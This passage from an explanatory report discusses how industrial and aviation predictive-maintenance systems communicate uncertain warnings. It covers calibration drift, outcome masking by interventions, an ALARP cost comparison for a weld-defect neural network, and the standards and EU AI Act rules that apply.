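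The example messages below assume a plant with an action threshold of 2%, except for the pump message, where the action is only to prepare a replacement. "Experimental support" means that people in laboratory tasks responded as intended to a similar kind of warning. It does not mean that anyone has tested the exact wording or tried it in a control room. "Design judgement" means that the row is based on calculations, accident reports or software tests, without a comparable test of how people respond.

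| Source of uncertainty | Message | Requested action | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little uncertainty: high probability and strong evidence | "Leak probability 90%. All four detectors working." | Isolate the compressor now | Experimental support: in the container experiments, people answered nearly all red alerts |
| Weak signal, with a check available | "Leak probability 5%. Slight rise at one detector." | Take a portable reading within five minutes; otherwise isolate | Experimental support for the check: Wiczorek and Manzey's participants checked 92% of amber alerts. The deadline is design judgement |
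| Faulty sensor | "Leak probability 3–20%, depending on pressure gauge 3, which is drifting." | Read the local gauge within five minutes; otherwise isolate | Design judgement |
| Missing data | "Detector 4 stopped sending at 09:12. No test or maintenance scheduled." | Look at the camera now; treat the lost signal as a possible sign of fire | Design judgement |
| Few similar cases | "Leak probability 10%, based on only ten similar episodes." | Ask the process specialist if there is time; otherwise isolate | Design judgement: labels naming the kind of uncertainty had no clear effect for Holstein and colleagues |
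| Random variation | "300 of 1,000 pumps with this vibration failed within a week." | Prepare a replacement now; more records of the same signal will not help | Design judgement |
| Unfamiliar conditions | "No leak estimate: new feedstock since Monday." | Reduce the load and take manual readings until engineers have checked the model | Design judgement |
| Conflicting evidence | "Flow meters indicate a leak. Gas detectors do not." | Inspect the pipe between the meters within five minutes; otherwise isolate | Partial experimental support: experts reviewed more disputed cases when software marked them |

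## Checking that stated confidence stays accurate in use

Before a plant installs a warning system, engineers can compare its stated probabilities with past events. This comparison is valid only while the plant resembles the one that produced those events. Sensors age, owners replace equipment, and once operators act on warnings, they prevent some of the events that would have shown whether the warnings were right.

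### How calibration lapses

A gas detector that slowly loses sensitivity makes the stated leak probabilities too low. Improvements to a machine can make stated failure probabilities too high. *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management* (Sindewald, Latini and Rice) describes an alert for a valve that regulates the temperature of air taken from the engines of the Boeing 737 MAX. Most failures began with a torn seal, so Boeing built an alert that detected the tear early. The supplier then modified the valve, and failures became much rarer.

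Suppose such an alert catches 80% of failing valves and wrongly flags 2% of healthy ones. If 5% of valves are failing, 68% of alerts are true. If the new design cuts the share of failing valves to 0.5%, only 17% of alerts are true, although neither the model nor the sensors have changed.

Engineers who know the new base rate can correct the stated probability:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

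A probability of 68% means odds of about 2.1 to 1. The base-rate odds have fallen to 0.095 times their old value, so the new odds are 0.2 to 1, or 17%. The correction assumes that the hit and false-alarm rates are still the same, which is doubtful if the new valve fails in different ways. Boeing is instead switching off the old alerts for airlines that report installing the modified valve. This has taken years because so many valves needed the change.

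### When acting on a warning hides the outcome

Suppose a model gives 100 warnings that a compressor seal will fail within a day, each with a stated probability of 80%. Operators stop the compressor after 90 of the warnings and keep it running after the other 10, which they consider implausible. The seal fails in 2 of those 10 cases.

The plant's record is compatible with anywhere from 2% to 92% of the warnings being true. The figure is 2% if the plant counts every stop without a failure as a false alarm, and 92% if it counts every stop as a success. In the 10 cases where the compressor kept running, 20% of the warnings were true, but operators chose those cases because they looked harmless.

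If all 90 stops are labeled "no failure" in this record, a model retrained on it will learn that the clearest signs of a failing seal are harmless.

One solution is to predict something a technician can still check after the stop, such as "seal worn beyond its limit". If technicians inspect all 100 seals that were given an 80% probability of wear and find 74 worn, the 95% interval for the true share is about 64% to 82%, which is consistent with the stated 80%. The display must then give the probability that the seal is worn rather than of imminent failure, because a worn seal may last another month.

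Boeing likewise aims to confirm, after someone acts on an alert, that the action resolved the condition. A resolved condition is weaker evidence than wear found by inspecting the removed part, because replacing a healthy part can also clear an alert, for example if the technician reconnects a loose cable in the process.

Investigating every weak warning would take too long, but a plant can investigate a random sample. The process-upset example had 808 yellow warnings. If engineers investigate 81 of them and find one real upset, they can estimate about 10 upsets among all 808, though the 95% interval extends to about 54. The sample has to be random because operators who picked the most suspicious cases would overestimate the total.

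A new model can also run for a few months without showing its warnings to operators. Because nobody acts on the warnings, engineers can more often see whether the predicted problem occurs. This is acceptable only if the existing alarms and automatic shutdown stay in place, and engineers need to agree beforehand when a warning is too serious to withhold.

Sindewald and colleagues suggest starting with how users respond when checking a catalogue of thousands of alerts. They rate alerts that users usually accept and complete as good, and those they reject or allow to expire as poor. Engineers then examine the worst ones in detail, after allowing for problems such as lost data or a shortage of spare parts.

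Reviewing the alerts that users rarely accept takes little effort, but acceptance measures trust more directly than accuracy. Users who overtrust an alert will keep accepting it, so it will escape review. Busy operators may also ignore good alerts. A plant that uses this method should therefore also inspect a few randomly chosen alerts from those its users accept most often.

### How slowly evidence builds up

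If 18 of 20 top-level warnings prove true, the observed predictive value is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 68% to 99%. The next table shows how the interval narrows as warnings accumulate if the share of true warnings stays at 90%. It assumes one top-level warning about every 11 days, as in the upset example.

| True warnings | 95% interval | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 68–99% | 7 months |
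| 45 of 50 | 78–97% | 18 months |
| 90 of 100 | 82–95% | 3 years |
| 180 of 200 | 85–94% | 6 years |

In six years, a plant could change its feedstock, replace its detectors and retrain the model several times. Each retraining also restarts the count of warnings, because the earlier ones came from a different model.

Even a small sample can reveal a large drop in accuracy. Suppose the display shows 90% confidence, and engineers review the model if 15 or fewer of 20 warnings prove true. If 90% is correct, they will review it unnecessarily about 4% of the time. If the true figure has fallen to 70%, they will review it 76% of the time. In the other 24% of cases, operators could work with the wrong figure for another seven months.

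The system's misses are much harder to count. In the upset example, inspecting a random 1% of the hours without a warning would take 189 inspections and find, on average, 0.05 missed upsets out of five. Engineers can work more efficiently by starting from events that come to light in other ways. For example, after every automatic shutdown, they can check whether the model had given a warning.

Plants with similar equipment can collect evidence faster by pooling their records, although a pooled figure of 90% could include one plant where it is only 60%. Releasing small amounts of test gas shows whether the detectors and the model respond to a leak, but it cannot show the predictive value, because the engineers decide how often the test leaks occur.

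Operators can detect some changes before anyone knows which warnings were true. Sindewald and colleagues recommend comparing the number of alerts per flight with the expected number during an initial "burn-in" period. If a plant expects 10 warnings a month and gets 30, something differs from the test conditions, though the count does not show whether the extra warnings are false.

### False alerts in aircraft maintenance

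Airlines and repair companies already have to decide how to act on predictions that may be wrong. *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* (Aviation Week, October 2026) reports that maintenance companies are changing their strategies to balance accuracy and risk.

Suresh Narayanan, who heads the repair company Jets MRO, told the US business aviation association NBAA that companies typically act when a model gives a 70–80% chance of failure within a set period, when a measurement approaches the manufacturer's limit, or when several related measurements worsen together. The last two triggers do not depend on the model's stated probabilities, so they are still useful if those probabilities are no longer accurate.

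Under the cost rule in the previous section, a threshold of 75% is right if an unexpected failure costs a third more than a planned replacement. That cost difference is plausible for a part whose failure delays a flight without endangering it. A high threshold also makes sense if mechanics can check new data after the next flight. A gas plant should not copy the 75% threshold, since the earlier example, with a $1,000,000 loss and a $20,000 action, gave a threshold of 2%.

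Sindewald and colleagues at Boeing focus on managing each alert from its development to its retirement. Engineers set a minimum performance level based on costs before they build the alert, and set limits for model drift early in its use. They retire the alert if it never reaches the minimum, or if a design change has removed the fault it was meant to detect. Sindewald and colleagues warn that keeping obsolete alerts leads to fatigue and distrust. They leave measuring how well this approach works to future research.

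Boeing also adjusts the logic and frequency of its alerts to suit customers' preferences. Users will probably like getting fewer alerts, but engineers need to check that the remaining ones still catch real faults.

### When is a model's risk low enough?

British safety regulation requires companies to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that the cost of reducing them further would be disproportionate to the benefit. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to a neural network used to find defects in X-ray images of welds. The paper's co-authors include HSE staff.

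The network classified 231 of 246 test images (94%) correctly. Di Francesco and colleagues compared its expected costs with those of a human inspector who charges £350 per image and is assumed to make no mistakes. In a hybrid approach, the inspector checks only images in which the network reports cracking or lack of penetration (weld metal that does not fill the full depth of the joint).

| True state of the weld | Inspector | Network alone | Hybrid |
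|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity (gas bubbles) | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The network recognised lack of penetration in all 60 test images that showed it, but using the network alone still costs more than using the inspector for these welds, because 60 correct answers cannot rule out a small error rate. The calculation starts by assuming that all four answers are equally likely, which works like adding one imaginary image for each answer. After 60 correct answers, the estimated chance that the network will call such a weld sound is therefore 1 in 64. A failure costs about £97,500 on average, so this chance adds roughly £1,500 to the expected cost per weld. The network would need about 271 correct answers in a row on this defect to become cheaper than the inspector.

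The hybrid does not solve this problem, because the inspector never sees an image that the network has classified as sound. It prevents unnecessary repairs but not missed defects. The inspector might catch some of those defects by also reviewing the "sound" images that the network classified with the lowest confidence.

The best choice also depends on how common defects are. If the three defect types are equally common, the hybrid is cheapest when fewer than about 15.5% of welds are defective. At 10%, it costs about £109 less per image than the inspector. If a new welding crew raised the defect rate to 20%, the hybrid would cost about £88 more per image than the inspector, even if the network's error rates stayed the same. Di Francesco and colleagues therefore advise companies to review the safety case when monitoring or a change in operations undermines its assumptions.

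They also calculate what further testing is worth. For 100 images of welds with lack of penetration, perfect knowledge of the network's error rates would be worth at most £5,107. More tests on sound welds would be worth nothing, because they would not be expected to change the choice of method.

Real inspectors make mistakes, so the comparison understates how well the network performs relative to them. The cheapest option may not be ALARP, because a precaution that costs slightly more than it saves is not disproportionately expensive and may still be required.

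### What standards and law require

The International Society of Automation's standard ISA-18.2 (2016) and its international counterpart, IEC 62682 (2022), cover alarm management in the process industries. Both define an alarm as a signal of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response. Plants have to justify each alarm, control changes to it and monitor how many alarms operators receive. An alarm's priority depends on the consequences and the time available. Neither standard requires the display to show how likely the alarm is to be true. A warning of a 5% chance of a leak fits the definition if the operator has to take a reading within five minutes.

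So far there is only guidance for AI in safety-related systems. ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies a system by its role, from usage level A1, where AI makes automatic decisions in a safety system, to level D, where AI has no influence on the safety function. The levels don't cover how the AI should tell an operator that it is uncertain. Flehmig and colleagues place their hydrogen forecaster at level D because the emergency shutdown works independently. A model at this level may keep learning during use, but each update makes its earlier record less relevant. The forecaster would presumably no longer belong at level D if a plant counted operators' responses to its forecasts towards the risk reduction required by the plant's safety case.

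The European Union's AI Act has more directly relevant rules for high-risk systems. Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, describe circumstances that could affect it, and help users interpret the output. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to overtrust it, and override it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life.

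None of these articles requires suppliers to state a probability with each warning or to report the predictive value. A supplier could declare only the upset system's overall accuracy of 95%. A regulator might object that this figure does not help users interpret a warning, but the law does not prescribe one that would.

These articles do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready. In December 2026, the position is as follows:

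| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance, published in 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, its planned successor | Still a committee draft in October 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 13–15, for uses listed in Annex III, such as critical infrastructure | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 13–15, for products covered by Annex I, such as lifts | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027, with AI requirements to follow by 2 August 2028 |

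The dates will not move if the standards are late, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The rules will cover systems put on the market before those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A plant could therefore use a system bought in 2027 for years without the rules applying to it.

For machinery, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the requirements for AI with a safety function, such as a device that prevents collisions, will move into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission still has to write these requirements, and there are no harmonised standards for AI under that regulation yet.

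The 2026 amendments exclude AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as convenience or optimising performance, from the high-risk category, but include any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A leak warning sold as a maintenance aid would therefore still be high-risk if people's safety depended on it.

Suppliers of high-risk systems will also have to monitor them after sale. The European Union has dropped its plan for a compulsory monitoring template, and the Commission must instead publish guidance that includes a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. That guidance would be a good place to request calibration records and a count of the cases in which an intervention hid the outcome.

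In the United States, the workplace safety agency OSHA has no rules specific to AI, but employers remain responsible for safety when they use it. An article in the National Law Review advises them to decide who reviews each alert and how quickly, and to audit the system again after changes to equipment or processes. It also recommends protecting workers from retaliation when they report AI failures. Such reports can reveal events that the system missed.

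### Training operators and involving them in design

The amended AI Act requires companies to support their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee any particular level of it. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) points out that companies that use high-risk systems have more specific duties on competence and training. Those duties are among the postponed rules.

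There is little evidence about what kind of training works for uncertain warnings. The closest evidence comes from the laboratory experiment in which feedback after each decision helped people use a good aid but not a poor one. Sindewald and colleagues count user training among the most important steps in releasing an alert, but do not measure its effect.

In a simulator, an operator can see 40 top-level warnings in a day, but seeing that many in the upset example would take more than a year. If nearly every simulated warning is real, operators may learn to act without checking. If only 9% are real, as in the upset example as a whole, 40 warnings will include fewer than four real events. Instructors can save time by including a higher share of real events, as long as they tell operators how the exercise differs from the control room.

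Operators can also contribute knowledge that developers lack. Boeing describes a case in which an airline flying the 787 found a pattern in its own data that indicated wear in a motor-driven compressor. Boeing and the airline validated the pattern together and built an alert that runs on board. Like the interviews with Swedish paper-mill operators, this case does not show whether involving users leads to better decisions.

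A company with several control rooms could test this by introducing a training course or a jointly designed display in one room at a time. Operators in every room would respond to the same set of recorded warnings before and after each change. Engineers would already know which of those warnings were true, so they could score the responses without waiting years for new events.
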